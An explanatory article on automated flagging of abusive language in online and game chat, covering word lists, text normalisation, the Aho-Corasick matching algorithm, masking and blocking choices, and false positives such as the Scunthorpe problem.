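# Automated flagging of abusive language in online chat: word lists, user scores and false positives

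## What chat filters look for and how flagging works

Automated flagging of abusive language uses software to find insults, slurs, threats and harassment in online chat messages. Chat services, streaming sites and multiplayer games depend on it because their users write far more than human moderators could read. The software compares each message with a list of forbidden words, or calculates a score for it, and then delivers the message, hides part of it or blocks it. When the software classifies a message as breaking the rules, it records a flag. Many services keep these flags on the sender's account and use them to decide whether to warn, mute (temporarily block from chatting) or ban the sender.

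### Swearing, flaming, harassment and hate speech

Profanity doesn't always have a target. Weld, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *CONDA*, labelled 44,869 chat messages from the team battle game Dota 2, and their guidelines give "kill the fucking helicopter" as an example of a message that attacks nobody. In context, another player's "happy fuck you day" was a cheer, written just after "gg" ("good game").

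Flaming means sending hostile or insulting messages to someone online, with or without swear words. In a 2026 */dev* post about bans in League of Legends, a game of the same type as Dota 2, Riot Games gives an example of what it calls mild flame: "idiot jungler why aren't you ganking my lane". (The jungler is a player whose job includes ambushing, or "ganking", opponents.) Dota players can insult a losing team with just "ez", short for "easy", meaning that the team was no challenge.

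Harassment is abuse aimed at a person, often repeated, with or without swear words. A player who calls a teammate useless once is flaming, but it becomes harassment if they follow the teammate from match to match saying it. Companies use the word more loosely, and the streaming site Twitch classifies a single insult as harassment. Repetition still matters in filter design, because software that checks one message at a time cannot detect it.

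Hate speech attacks people for a trait such as religion, colour, sexual orientation or disability. Its plainest form is the slur, a word used to demean a group that shares such a trait. But "Someone of your background must find this task challenging", an example from *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025), demeans people in a similar way without a slur.

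Services differ on whether swearing alone breaks their rules. In *Addressing player chat reporting tool*, Mojang promises players of its game Minecraft that it won't ban anyone just for swearing. Riot Games also allows strong language that doesn't demean anyone, but it forbids slurs in any context. Roblox, a games platform with many young users, treats any swear word as a violation. Twitch leaves much of the choice to the person running the channel, who sets a filter strength from 0 to 4 for each of eight kinds of content. Twitch's preset level 2 sets the filter for swearing to 0, bullying to 1, and the other six to 2.

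A filter that searches for bad words has a limited view of abuse, because the two overlap only in part. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) separates explicit abuse, which contains a slur or swear word, from implicit abuse, which contains none, and from the harmless use of the same words. A word search is suited only to explicit abuse. In the Dota 2 messages studied by Weld and colleagues, annotators marked 13.3% as explicitly abusive and 6.4% as implicitly abusive, so about a third of the abuse was implicit. A good part of that third is "ez", which the team treated as a veiled insult.

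### The path of a message

If a player types "ur an 1D10T" in a game whose word list contains "idiot", the server first normalises the message, or rewrites it in a standard form. It changes capitals to small letters and turns digits that stand in for letters back into letters, so "1D10T" becomes "idiot". It then searches the result for listed words. Some systems also score the message, either by adding points for what they find or by using a trained model to estimate how likely it is to be abusive, and act when the score reaches a threshold.

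If the filter finds nothing, the message goes out, usually with no delay that players would notice. If it finds something, the service can block the message or mask it, so that other players see a row of symbols. Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) describes a gentler treatment for swearing. The company had long replaced forbidden text with # signs, which could hide useful messages such as a friend's warning about a monster. Its software now rewrites some messages, so that "Hurry tf up!" might arrive as "Hurry up!", and notifies everyone in the chat of the change.

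Twitch's AutoMod tool holds a suspect message until a human moderator allows or rejects it. According to Twitch's announcement of the tool, *Moderators are the sword now AutoMod is the shield* (2016), the sender learns that the message is waiting for review. Holding messages suits a channel with moderators on duty, but it would work less well in a fast match, where a call for help that arrives a minute late is useless.

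The flag stays on the sender's record after the message has scrolled out of view. On Roblox, a rewritten swear word still counts as a violation, and users who keep swearing face the same consequences as before. Most platforms penalise users only after several flags, but serious cases can be treated differently. Riot Games, for example, can ban a player permanently for a first offence.

### Checking every message or waiting for a report

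Some services review a conversation only after someone reports it, instead of scanning every message as described above. In League of Legends, a single report is enough to start an automated review, which Riot Games says takes minutes. The system considers the match's chat log, the game data and the accused player's history of reports. In Rocket League, a football game played with cars, submitting a report uploads the latest messages from that channel for review, according to Epic Games' *Voice and Text Reporting in Rocket League*.

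Minecraft uses both reports and automated filtering. Mojang does not monitor chat on private Java Edition servers, but a human investigator reviews each report. On Bedrock Edition and Realms (servers that Mojang runs for players), an automated filter checks messages as they are sent and passes some to human reviewers.

When a system waits for a report, the reviewer, human or machine, can read the whole conversation and take minutes to decide, and friends who swear at each other for fun are unlikely to report one another. But by then the target has read the insult, and abuse that nobody reports goes unpunished. Only a check before delivery can keep the target from seeing the message, and the software must then decide at once, using only what the players have typed so far.

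### Why chat is hard to judge

Chat messages are usually very short. The Dota 2 messages in Weld and colleagues' dataset average 3.71 words. In *Toxicity in Twitch Chats*, Fuchs, Rupp and colleagues (2026) gathered 20.2 million messages from 4,452 streams and found that 34.7% consisted of one word. Jia (2026), in *In-game Toxic Detection*, attributes the brevity of game chat to people typing while they play and saving longer remarks for before or after the match.

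A short message often can't be understood without the one before it. "Not a good pudg" is about the person playing Pudge, a character in Dota 2, but it looks like a comment on the character unless one sees the preceding message, "worst hookshot ever". "Gg" can be polite or sarcastic, and it appears in every class of message that Weld and colleagues distinguished, including the abusive ones.

Game vocabulary also causes false positives, because players routinely talk about killing, shooting and dying. Weld and colleagues merged several existing lists of toxic words and used software to mark those words automatically. In messages that human annotators had judged harmless, the software marked "dead" 89 times and "wtf" 331 times. More capable software makes related mistakes. In *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats*, Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen (2025) tested GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language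 model that was already old at the time, and found that it flagged ordinary game terms, players' nicknames and plain criticism of someone's play.

Players also write in many languages, sometimes within one match. Yang, Tullo and Rabbany (2025), in *Unified Game Moderation*, examined a week of chat from two Ubisoft games and found that 80% of it was in English, followed by French, German, Japanese, Portuguese and Russian. A filter can't reliably pick the right word list for each message, because the language identification tool they used is less accurate on short texts. Their own detection model performed much better in some languages than in others and did worst in Japanese, but the Japanese sample was unusual because most of it was text that was translated or written to fool the system.

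A service has to do all this before it delivers a message, which limits how much computing it can use on each one. Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen put a filter of banned patterns at under 1 millisecond per message and a light trained classifier at under 10. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, accessed over the internet, took about 700 and 1,100 milliseconds. A one-second delay is tolerable in a forum but long in a shooting game.

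### Counting the errors

A filter can make two kinds of error. A false positive is an acceptable message or innocent user that the system flags, and a false negative is an abusive message or user that it misses. Riot Games acknowledges that its own system makes both kinds of error and offers players a manual review of penalties they think are mistaken.

The table shows an invented example, in which a filter has checked 100 messages and people have then judged the same messages by hand.

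| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 8 | 2 (false negatives) | 10 |
| Acceptable | 4 (false positives) | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged messages that are abusive. Here it is 8 out of 12, or 67%, so a third of the flagged messages are acceptable. Recall is the share of abusive messages that the filter flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Raising one tends to lower the other. If the operator lowers the threshold, the filter will probably catch one or both of the abusive messages it missed, but it will also flag more of the 90 acceptable ones.

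The base rate is the share of all messages that are abusive, in this case 10%. When it is low, accuracy, the share of correct decisions, is a poor guide. This filter is right 94 times out of 100, but one that never flagged anything would be right 90 times. Real base rates are often lower. Fuchs and colleagues used a language model to label their Twitch messages and got 2.4%. As abuse becomes rarer, a larger share of the same filter's flags fall on innocent messages.

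Published base rates are hard to compare because they depend on what the labellers count as abuse. Weld and colleagues found abuse in 19.7% of their Dota 2 chat, while another set of Dota 2 messages, which Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen used for testing, has nearly 32% if mild cases are included. Precision and recall also depend on the labels, and people disagree about which messages are abusive, so a filter's apparent mistakes may sometimes only reflect differences between readers. When three game researchers judged 100 Twitch messages for Fuchs and colleagues, their agreement averaged 0.55 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Weld and colleagues reported closer agreement, at 0.785 among four annotators who played games. Including two non-players lowered the figure to 0.755, and the team left the rest of the labelling to players. The two studies measured agreement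 slightly differently, so the gap between them means little.

### From an e-mail filter to three families of method

Automatic filters of this kind go back at least to the 1990s. Cohen's *Offensive message interceptor for computers*, a US patent filed in November 1996 and granted in August 1998, describes a program for e-mail. Cohen wrote that companies and schools that provided e-mail already banned offensive language in their user contracts, but enforced the ban by having people read messages after a recipient complained. He objected that this was inconsistent and invaded the sender's privacy.

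Cohen's program ran on the computer that handled outgoing mail and searched each message for profane substrings, or runs of letters that can appear even inside a longer word, before sending it. If it found one, it put brackets around the letters and returned the message to the sender with an explanation, and the sender could edit the text and try again. One advantage, according to Cohen, was that nobody else saw the message and nobody faced a penalty. Searching for substrings also catches innocent words, a flaw that became notorious the same year, when the internet provider AOL turned away residents of the English town of Scunthorpe because of four letters in the town's name.

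Word lists are still widely used. Discord, a chat service popular with players, offers the people who run its communities ready-made lists, including one of insults and slurs, and lets them add their own. A second type of filter uses hand-written, weighted rules, in which each listed word or suspicious pattern adds points to the message's score. Smokey, a 1997 research program, was an early attempt to recognise hostile messages using rules about phrasing as well as vocabulary. A third type, the toxicity classifier, is a model that learns from labelled examples to estimate how likely a message is to be abusive. This type also includes large language models that can now do the same job from written instructions.

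Large services combine these methods. Roblox's filter uses rules, which the company can update within minutes in response to world events, and a set of small specialised models. Messages that the small models can't classify confidently go to much larger ones. Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen propose a similar cascade for game chat, with human moderators as the last stage. The first stage is a hand-made list of banned patterns, because a list takes very little compute and catches the most blatant messages before any model processes them.

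## Building a word list and matching it to messages

### Where the words come from

Few operators have to write a word list from scratch. Free lists are available on the code-sharing site GitHub, and Stream's *Top Moderation Keyword Filters & Blocklists for 2026* recommends two of them as a baseline, LDNOOBW (short for "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words") and Google Profanity Words. It adds that a plain list isn't enough. Stream has an interest in saying this because it sells moderation software, but a borrowed list does need work. It probably lacks gaming taunts such as "ez" and may include words that players often use innocently.

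According to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Steam introducing optional chat filters for profanity and slurs*, Valve, which runs the game shop and chat service Steam, drew on several sources to make one list of strong profanity and one of slurs, and compared them with a large sample of game chat. Variants of five words made up about 75% of the profanity and slurs in the sample. PC Gamer's *Steam introduces customizable chat filtering* reports that variants of one word accounted for over 56%. A short list can therefore catch most swearing. But these percentages measure only how often words appear, and a rare slur can hurt far more than a common swear word.

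Valve also gets words from its users, who can add entries to a personal filter. TechPowerUp quotes Valve telling users that these additions help it improve the shared list.

Every word has variants, such as plurals, verb forms and compounds. An operator can list them all, but the list soon becomes very long. One setting in Photon's *Chat Filter*, an add-on for game developers, checks messages against more than 400,000 "signatures". Software can also work out some variants itself. Stream's *Filters* describes an option that makes an entry match both its singular and its plural. Such a rule helps much less in Finnish or Turkish, where one noun can have dozens of forms.

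### Separate lists for different words and audiences

An operator with a single word list has to treat a mild swear word and a racial slur alike, so many products divide the list. Discord has a ready-made list for severe profanity that lets mild cursing through, and each community can exempt words from it. In Vivox, the chat service of the game-software company Unity, a game can have a different severity level for each type of offence. Unity's *Chat filter settings* explains that a game could forbid all links and still allow mild profanity. Stream attaches an action to each list. In its sample configuration, a message with a listed swear word disappears, while one with a phone number is only flagged.

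The choice of list also depends on the audience's age. Photon's adult setting allows common swear words and blocks only the worst terms, while its stricter teenage setting counts "wtf" and "ass" as vulgar. For young children, Photon instead uses an allowlist, or list of permitted words, and rejects anything that isn't close in spelling to a real word. This can block insults that nobody has listed yet, but it can also block players' names, which look like spelling mistakes.

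Photon also adjusts the list to the sender's behaviour. When users on a teenage setting keep breaking the rules, Photon assumes they are looking for ways round the filter and starts blocking "grey" terms that other players can use freely.

Each language needs its own list, because a word that is offensive in one can be ordinary in another. "Slut", for example, is Swedish for "end". The software must therefore know which language each message is in. According to Unity's *Filter and censor messages with the adaptive chat filter*, the game has to state the language with every message. PlayFab Party, Microsoft's chat service for games, detects it automatically and covers more than 100 languages. Either method can get the language wrong when players in a match speak different languages. A player whose game is set to English may type in Swedish, and automatic detection has little text to analyze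 in a three-word message.

People who run a channel or community often know best which words cause trouble there. Twitch and YouTube both let them add their own words to the list. YouTube applies these entries to comments as well as live chat, according to its *Manage your channel's moderation settings*.

### Keeping the list in order

A list that several people edit for years fills up with entries that nobody can explain. Twitch records who added each blocked term, when they added it, when somebody last changed it and when it expires, if ever. An expiry date suits a word that will only matter for a few weeks, such as the name of someone at the centre of a passing row. Twitch's record has no field for why a term was blocked, but Discord's programming interface accepts a reason when a moderator creates or changes a rule. A short note ("used to mock a player who left in May") can save a later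 moderator from guessing whether an entry is safe to delete.

CommunityOne's *Discord AutoMod Guide* recommends a monthly review in which moderators remove or narrow the entries that caused false positives and add terms that the filter missed. CommunityOne offers no evidence for the monthly interval, but waiting for complaints would be worse, because many players whose messages vanish will retype them instead of complaining.

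Moderators can also test an entry before it affects anyone. Twitch has an API that checks whether a channel's settings and blocked terms would stop a test message. In its documentation's example, "i hate you!" fails and "butterflies and unicorns" passes. A more useful test would be to run each new entry on a few thousand recent messages and have someone read the ones it stops.

### The case for and against a secret list

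Steam lets users download a word list, but Hypertext reports that it contains only the user's own additions, not the built-in lists. Keeping a list secret is useful because a player who has the full list can look for words and spellings it lacks. The list is also unpleasant to read, particularly on a service for children. Sometimes the entries are sensitive. Twitch lets a broadcaster keep a private list alongside the public one, and the broadcaster might put a home address on it. Moderators' software can read and edit only the public list.

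When a company keeps its word list secret, users can't avoid a word they don't know is forbidden, and nobody outside the company can spot a bad entry before it blocks someone. Secrecy also gives limited protection, because anyone can send messages and see which get through. Shukla et al. (2025) tested Twitch's AutoMod systematically in this way. On some of their datasets, up to 94% of hateful messages passed, but AutoMod removed all of them once the researchers added slurs, which showed that the filter relies on slurs even though they hadn't seen its word list. AutoMod also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless examples that used sensitive words to teach or to empower.

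As a compromise, a service can keep the full list private but tell each sender which word stopped the message, much as Cohen's e-mail program did in the 1990s. A patient user could still reconstruct the list one entry at a time, but everyone else would learn why their message was blocked. It is unclear how much keeping the list secret reduces abuse, so secrecy seems a weak reason to leave innocent senders guessing.

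### Putting messages in a standard form

A filter usually normalises a copy of the message and leaves the original unchanged, as Stream does with the messages it stores. The listed words have to go through the same steps, or they won't match. To mask a word, the software must also track which characters in the original correspond to those in the copy.

The first step is case folding, which changes capital letters to lowercase so that one entry covers "idiot", "Idiot" and "IDIOT". But this also makes the name Dick look the same as the insult.

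The second step is Unicode normalisation. Unicode, the standard that gives a number to each character in the world's scripts, often has several ways of writing the same thing. The letter Ç, for example, can be a single character or a C followed by a separate cedilla. The two look the same but are stored as different strings, so a direct comparison doesn't match them. Canonical normalisation merges only equivalents of this kind. Compatibility normalisation also merges characters that look different but stand for the same letter or number, such as full-width and ordinary letters, or a superscript 9 and a plain 9. This helps a filter match words that players write in decorative characters. *Unicode Normalization Forms* (Unicode Consortium, 2026) warns that the compatibility forms "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text", because they erase distinctions that can affect the meaning. The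 harm is small in a copy used only for searching. Removing accents, which some filters do at the same stage, causes more trouble because it turns the Spanish "año" (year) into "ano" (anus).

Next, the software shortens repeated letters, so that "idiooot" becomes "idiot". But many English words have double letters. If the software reduces every run to one letter, "good" becomes "god", and the listed word "ass" becomes "as", which would match a large share of all messages. A more careful rule shortens only runs of three or more, and tries both one letter and two. This leaves "good" unchanged and keeps "as" from matching "ass", although "goood" could still become "god".

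The fourth step replaces characters that look like ordinary letters. The Cyrillic а and the Latin a look the same on screen, and the Unicode Consortium publishes a table that maps thousands of such characters to a common form. To compare two strings, a program replaces the characters in both and checks whether the results are identical. Two characters either match or don't, so if one looks like a second and the second looks like a third, the first and third count as the same even if they are not very similar. The Consortium says the test can therefore be "overly inclusive". It also warns that a search for words that have a lookalike in another script will flag many legitimate words in Latin or Cyrillic letters.

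The Consortium's table helps to expose fakes, such as a "paypal" with a Cyrillic а, but it doesn't fit the way people write in chat. It turns the digit 1 into a small L, whereas a player who writes "1D10T" means an I. Chat filters need their own table of digits and symbols, and Stream has an optional one that makes "w0m@n" match "woman". Ordinary numbers can then match listed words. If the table turns 4 into A and 5 into S, a filter that lists "ass" will flag a player who offers a sword for 455 gold.

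The steps can also interfere with each other. The developer paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* compares the look-alike table, which has about 6,565 mappings, with compatibility normalisation. They disagree, for example, on the old-fashioned long s (ſ), which normalisation turns into an s and the table into an f. The result depends on which step comes first, so the designers have to choose an order and keep to it.

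Finally, the program splits the message into words, usually at spaces and punctuation, so that it can tell a listed word from the same letters inside a longer one. Japanese, Chinese and Thai don't put spaces between words, so a filter for those languages needs a dictionary or a trained model to find the boundaries. Some filters also rejoin the pieces to catch words typed with gaps, but this can cause false matches, such as the "ass" that appears in "as suspected" when the space is removed.

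### Whole words, parts of words and patterns

Whole-word matching is the cautious choice and the default at Stream, where the entry "house" doesn't match "lighthouse". However, somebody has to list every compound and ending. Substring matching catches forms that nobody thought to list, but it also produces false positives such as "Scunthorpe".

Discord's *Auto Moderation* offers two options in between. A moderator can add an asterisk to the end of an entry to match all words that begin with it, or to the front to match all words that end with it. For example, "*cat" flags "bobcat" and "copycat". Short entries still need care because, as CommunityOne points out, "ass*" also matches "assistant". AccelByte, which sells online services to game studios, lets the operator settle such cases one at a time. In its *Chat profanity filters*, each entry has one list of longer words to censor and another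 of longer words to allow. For "ass", the examples are "asshole" and "mass", respectively. This gives the operator precise control, but only over the words on those lists.

Twitch blocks a message if it contains all the words of a listed phrase, in any order, so the entry "hi there" also blocks "there hi". A phrase made of common words could block unrelated messages.

A regular expression is a pattern that describes many strings. The pattern "idiots?" matches both "idiot" and "idiots", because the question mark makes the s optional. Discord recommends regular expressions for misspellings and for things too numerous to list, such as e-mail addresses. Regular expressions are harder to read than plain words, though, and a small mistake in one can block a lot of harmless chat. Some are also very slow to search for. Stream allows at most 100 patterns in a list, each up to 60 characters long, while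 a list of plain words can have 10,000 entries.

### Finding every listed word in one pass

The simplest way to search a message is to try each listed word at every position. The time this takes grows with the number of words multiplied by the length of the message. With 10,000 words and a message of 30 characters, the program makes about 300,000 checks. A modern computer can do this quickly for one message, but a large service has to repeat the search for every message its users send.

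*Efficient String Matching* (Aho and Corasick, 1975) describes an algorithm that searches for all the listed words at once. Aho and Corasick developed it while working on a library search program at Bell Laboratories, and it is now a standard method for matching long lists. The algorithm first arranges the words in a tree. Each branch is a letter, and words that begin with the same letters share the first part of their path. To search a message, the program reads one letter at a time and follows the matching branch. It reports a match when it reaches the end of a listed word.

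When the next letter has no matching branch, a simple program would go back in the message and start again one letter after its previous starting point. Aho and Corasick avoid this with failure links, which the program computes in advance. Each point in the tree has a link to the point that spells the longest shorter ending of the matched letters that also begins a listed word. If there is no such ending, the link leads back to the start of the tree. The program follows the link and tries the same letter again from there, so it never rereads earlier letters.

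Three of the four words in Aho and Corasick's example, "he", "she" and "hers", show how this works. The tree has two branches at the start. One runs h, he, her, hers, and the other runs s, sh, she. The point "sh" has a failure link to "h", because "sh" ends in h and a listed word begins with h. Similarly, "she" links to "he", and "hers" links to "s". The other links lead to the start. Since "she" ends in "he", the program also records both words as found when the search reaches "she". The table shows the search through the text "ushers".

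| Letter read | Point reached in the tree | Words found |
|---|---|---|
| u | start (no listed word begins with u) | none |
| s | s | none |
| h | sh | none |
| e | she | she, he |
| r | her, after following the failure link from "she" to "he" | none |
| s | hers | hers |

The program read six letters and followed one failure link, which makes seven steps. Aho and Corasick proved that a text of n characters always takes fewer than 2n steps, however many words are on the list. Each letter takes the program at most one level deeper into the tree, and each failure link takes it at least one level back up, so it can't follow more links than it has read letters. The 30-character message therefore needs fewer than 60 steps. Reporting many matches takes some extra time. Building the tree takes time in proportion to the total length of the listed words, but the program only has to do it when the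 list changes.

In the library program, a search for 15 keywords took 0.79 hours of processor time with the old method and 0.18 hours with the new one. For 24 keywords, the time fell from 1.27 hours to 0.21. Searching for 24 keywords instead of 15 therefore took about 60% longer with the old method, but only about 17% longer with the new one.

An even simpler method works for a filter that matches only single whole words: split the message and look up each word in an index. This also takes about the same time for a long list as for a short one. The tree is more useful for substrings and phrases, but it also matches parts of words, such as "he" in "ushers". A whole-word filter that uses it therefore has to check the characters on either side of each match. Aho and Corasick offered a similar way to restrict matches to librarians, who would want "ion" to find "ions" but not "motion".

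### Masking, blocking, holding and leaving the choice to readers

Masking replaces the match with symbols and delivers the rest of the message. In PlayFab Party, Microsoft replaces only the offensive words with asterisks, so a false positive hides only one word. Photon instead replaces every character in the message except the spaces, so a single false positive makes the whole message unreadable. Readers can usually guess the masked word in a familiar insult, as PC Gamer's *Steam's new chat filter lets you customise what words you see* notes.

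Blocking keeps the whole message from everyone. Discord can block a message before it appears, and the same rule can also temporarily mute the sender (a "timeout"). Blocking protects the target better than masking does, but each false positive does more harm, so it suits entries that have almost no innocent use.

Of these responses, only holding a message for a moderator, as Twitch's AutoMod does, lets a person correct a mistake before it does harm. But it takes a lot of moderators' time. In 2017 AutoMod screened about 20% of all Twitch chat before it appeared, according to Petrocelli (2017), who was announcing a new version of the tool. That version let streamers list terms for AutoMod to block at once or let through, so that moderators didn't have to review words the streamer had already decided on. On YouTube, channel owners can choose to hold comments that contain links or hashtags.

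With a recipient-side filter, each reader decides what to see. In PlayFab Party, the recipient's setting applies whatever the sender has chosen, and a game can offer a button that reveals the original text. Steam offers more options. How-To Geek's *How to Disable Steam's Chat Filter or Customize It* explains that users can filter both profanity and slurs, only slurs, or neither, and can keep personal lists of words to hide always or never. By default, Steam does not filter messages from friends. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Steam's new Chat Filtering options let you fine-tune effing and blinding* gives Valve's reasons, which are that marginalised groups sometimes reclaim slurs for their own use and that friends often take strong language differently than strangers do.

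GamesBeat's *Steam chat tool removes slurs, but it should remove the slur users* argues that Steam's filter, which leaves the choice to readers, risks shifting responsibility from Steam to individuals. The objection is strong if the service only hides the word. On Steam, senders see their own words unchanged, so they can't easily probe the filter, but they also get no hint that anything was wrong. A service can avoid this by letting readers choose what they see while the software records a flag for every slur, whether or not anyone had the filter on, so that discipline doesn't depend on readers' settings.

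Operators also have to decide what happens when the filter breaks down. Photon lets the developer choose whether to stop all messages until the filter is working again or deliver them unchecked. If PlayFab Party fails to check a message, it delivers only asterisks. Stopping the chat is probably better in a children's game, but among adults in the middle of a match, a few minutes of unfiltered chat may do less harm than silence.

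## Why innocent words get blocked, and how to reduce it

### AOL and Scunthorpe

The best-known mistake by a word filter dates from April 1996, when Doug Blackie tried to register with AOL using his surname and his home town, Scunthorpe, in the north of England. The registration program refused the combination because the second to fifth letters of "Scunthorpe" spell a vulgar word. After discussing the problem with AOL's staff, Blackie found that the program would accept him as a resident of "Sconthorpe".

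The earliest report that later accounts trace back to is an article in the Scunthorpe Evening Telegraph of 9 April 1996. Two days later, the online newsletter Computer underground Digest published Blackie's own account with the article attached. RISKS Digest (1996), a newsletter about the dangers of computer systems, carried a summary on 25 April.

Some details have changed in the retelling. An AOL spokeswoman told the local paper, "We have renamed the town in order not to cause offense", and added that technicians were working to remove the block (Smith 2016, *What Made Scunthorpe Famous*), so the new spelling was a stopgap. The New Daily (2018) writes instead that AOL solved the problem by renaming the town. Blackie had trouble opening an account, but Language Log's *Taboo toponymy* reports that AOL subscribers in the town lost access to the web.

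In the next issue of RISKS Digest (1996), Flavian Wallis pointed out that the new spelling, "Sconthorpe", contains the French equivalent of the same vulgar word. Jack Campin added that the "America" in AOL's own name contains "am", which means the same thing in Turkish.

AOL had made a related mistake a few months earlier. According to *AOL Censors Gay Video Titles, Finds "Buns" Acceptable but "Studs" Too Sleazy* (1995), a bulletin from the American Civil Liberties Union, the company banned the word "breast" and relented after several days of protest by breast cancer patients. When a filter blocks innocent text because of the letters in it, programmers now call the error the Scunthorpe problem, after the town.

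### Later cases

Surnames cause some of the most persistent false positives. In 2004 Craig Cockburn reported that Microsoft's Hotmail would not accept his surname. Hotmail first told him to spell it "C0ckburn", with a zero, and later lifted the ban. A different filter caught his work e-mail because his job title, software specialist, contains "Cialis", an erection drug that spammers often advertise. In 2010 he had trouble registering on the BBC's website, again because of the first four letters of his surname.

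Automatic replacement can do more damage than blocking. In 2008 OneNewsNow, a site run by the conservative American Family Association, published a news agency's report on the sprinter Tyson Gay. Its software changed every "gay" to "homosexual", including his surname. Other programs have replaced "ass" with "butt" inside longer words, turning "classic" into "clbuttic" and "assassinate" into "buttbuttinate".

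Masking words with asterisks is less misleading than replacing them, because readers can see that something is missing. One weekend in December 2011, the programme guide of the British television company Virgin Media listed Alfred Hitchc**k, Jarvis C**ker and a football club called A**enal. Index on Censorship's *UK* (2011) reported that the company blamed a "temporarily over-zealous profanity checker". Viewers could still work out what was on, whereas someone who reads "Tyson Homosexual" and doesn't know the athlete has no sign that software has altered the name.

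On social networks, users can be punished as well as having a message blocked. In January 2021 Facebook apologised for muting and banning people who had mentioned Plymouth Hoe, a landmark in Devon, because its system had flagged "hoe" as an insult to women. In March 2025 a moderation tool on Reddit flagged the name "Luigi" to be checked for violent content. The name had become sensitive because of Luigi Mangione, the suspect in the killing of an American insurance executive, but it also belongs to a popular Nintendo character.

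The most recent case came in October 2026, thirty years after AOL's mistake, when Chaosium, the publisher of the role-playing game *Call of Cthulhu*, announced that its new products would rename the fictional god Shub-Niggurath "Shub-Gorath". It gave the Scunthorpe problem as a main reason, because content filters were treating the old name as a racial slur. Chaosium found it easier to change the name than to get other companies to change their filters.

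### When the listed word isn't really there

The simplest kind of false positive occurs when the letters of a listed word appear inside a longer, innocent one, as in Scunthorpe, Hitchcock and Arsenal. These accidental matches are more common in languages that form long compounds. The German "Staatsexamen" (state examination) contains "sex" because "Staats" ends in "s" and "Examen" begins with "ex".

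A filter that removes spaces can also flag innocent phrases, because it finds "ass" in "as soon". A narrower rule would rejoin only runs of single letters. It would turn "i d i o t" into "idiot" and leave "as soon" alone, but it would miss "id iot".

Filters that search for words with a similar sound or spelling can also block innocent words. In 2008 the free wireless service in Whakatāne, a town in New Zealand, blocked searches for the town's name. In Māori "wh" usually sounds like an f, and the filter's phonetic analysis matched the first syllable to a swear word. In London, the Horniman Museum had trouble with its e-mail in 2004 because, according to Smith, its own spam filter matched the name to "horny man".

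Better matching can fix nearly all of these errors, because the program only needs to find where words begin and end. In 2016, Facebook refused to let a band pay to promote its concert in Scunthorpe. Kelly Strain of Inversoft, which sells filters that recognise embedded words, then argued that Facebook simply needed such a filter. Strain was right about Scunthorpe, but the same filter would not have helped people discussing Plymouth Hoe, where "Hoe" is a separate word.

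### When the word is there but the message is innocent

Many of the words that filters block also have an innocent meaning. In 2020 the online meeting platform of a palaeontology conference blocked the word "bone". In 2011 a filter flagged an e-mail from a local councillor in the English Midlands because it mentioned faggots, a kind of meatball in that region. Abbreviations cause more trouble because the same few letters can stand for many things. Facebook took down the page of CP Teens UK, a charity for young people with cerebral palsy, for a year because "CP" can also mean child pornography.

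Filters can also block harmless foreign words that look like offensive English ones. Using the right word list for each language can solve part of the problem, but people often use foreign phrases in English sentences. In 2018 an American mother ordered a graduation cake with the Latin honour "summa cum laude" on it. The supermarket's website rejected the word "cum". She explained the phrase in the special instructions, but the cake still arrived reading "Summa --- Laude".

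Some names fall into each group. Whole-word matching prevents false matches on Cockburn and Kuntz (the surname of an AOL community leader who, Smith writes, couldn't use it on the service). It doesn't help people called Gay or Dick, because their names are identical to listed words. Capital letters can sometimes suggest that a word is a name, but chat users often leave them out.

People also repeat abusive words to report or discuss them. A player who types "he called me a" followed by the slur is asking for help, but the filter may flag the victim's message as well as the abuser's. Similarly, in 2003 a new spam filter at the British House of Commons blocked e-mails about the Sexual Offences Bill, which members were debating at the time.

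Friendly swearing, such as the Dota 2 cheer "happy fuck you day", is even harder to classify because the same words can be an attack when a stranger types them. Past messages between the two players would help, as would a record that they are friends.

To judge whether a slur is harmless when members of a group use it among themselves, a program would need information about who is speaking, who is listening and how the listeners take it. Most services don't record their users' ethnicity or sexual orientation, and have good reasons not to. Even a human moderator could only guess from the conversation. Shukla and colleagues tested Twitch's AutoMod and found that it often blocks sensitive words even when people use them to teach or to empower.

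Newspapers prefer stories about towns and surnames, so published cases are a poor guide to how often each cause occurs. In game chat, ordinary words with a second meaning are probably a bigger source of false positives than names. For example, Weld and colleagues' software kept marking "dead" in harmless messages. Checking word boundaries would not prevent these errors.

### What the remedies fix and what they cost

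Whole-word matching removes the largest group of absurd errors. Language Log describes substring searching as much more dangerous, and the cases above support this. But whole-word matching requires listing every compound and ending, and it misses "youidiot", so anyone who learns how the filter works can get past it by leaving out a space.

An exception list names longer words or phrases in which the filter should ignore a match. Whakatāne solved its problem by adding the town's name to one. The filter has to apply each exception to a particular match, not to the whole message. Suppose it searches for "arse" even inside other words, with "Arsenal" as an exception, and a player writes "Arsenal fans talk out of their arse". The filter ignores the match inside "Arsenal" but flags the message because the second "arse" is outside any exception. If it let through every message that contained an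 exception, players could protect any insult by adding "Arsenal".

Exceptions are precise, but most are added only after the filter has made a mistake, such as turning away a resident of a town because of the town's name. Many people blocked this way won't complain. The list is also never finished, because players keep inventing names for characters, teams and items.

An operator can check the longer word against a dictionary instead of collecting exceptions one by one. If the dictionary contains "assistant" or "cocktail", the filter ignores the blocked word inside it. This covers thousands of words and still catches newly invented insults, which aren't in the dictionary. But many dictionaries include "dickhead", so the operator must list such compounds separately and search for them first. Misspellings, which are common in chat, also fail the check, so "assisstant" would still be flagged.

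Ordinary dictionaries often leave out proper names, so the check would also need lists of places and surnames. The operator should limit these lists to longer names that contain a blocked word, such as Cockburn. If the lists also included surnames that are identical to a blocked word, such as "Dick", the filter would allow the word when it is used as an insult.

Rules that check neighbouring words can deal with some second meanings. A filter can allow "hoe" after "Plymouth", "breast" before "cancer" and "cum" before "laude". Such rules work well for fixed phrases, but this one would still block "see you on the Hoe", which people in Plymouth also say. A broader rule, such as flagging "idiot" only when "you" is nearby, would spare a player who writes "I'm such an idiot", but it would also allow "what an idiot", which in a match is usually about a teammate. Each added rule makes the filter's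 behaviour harder to predict, especially when several apply to the same message.

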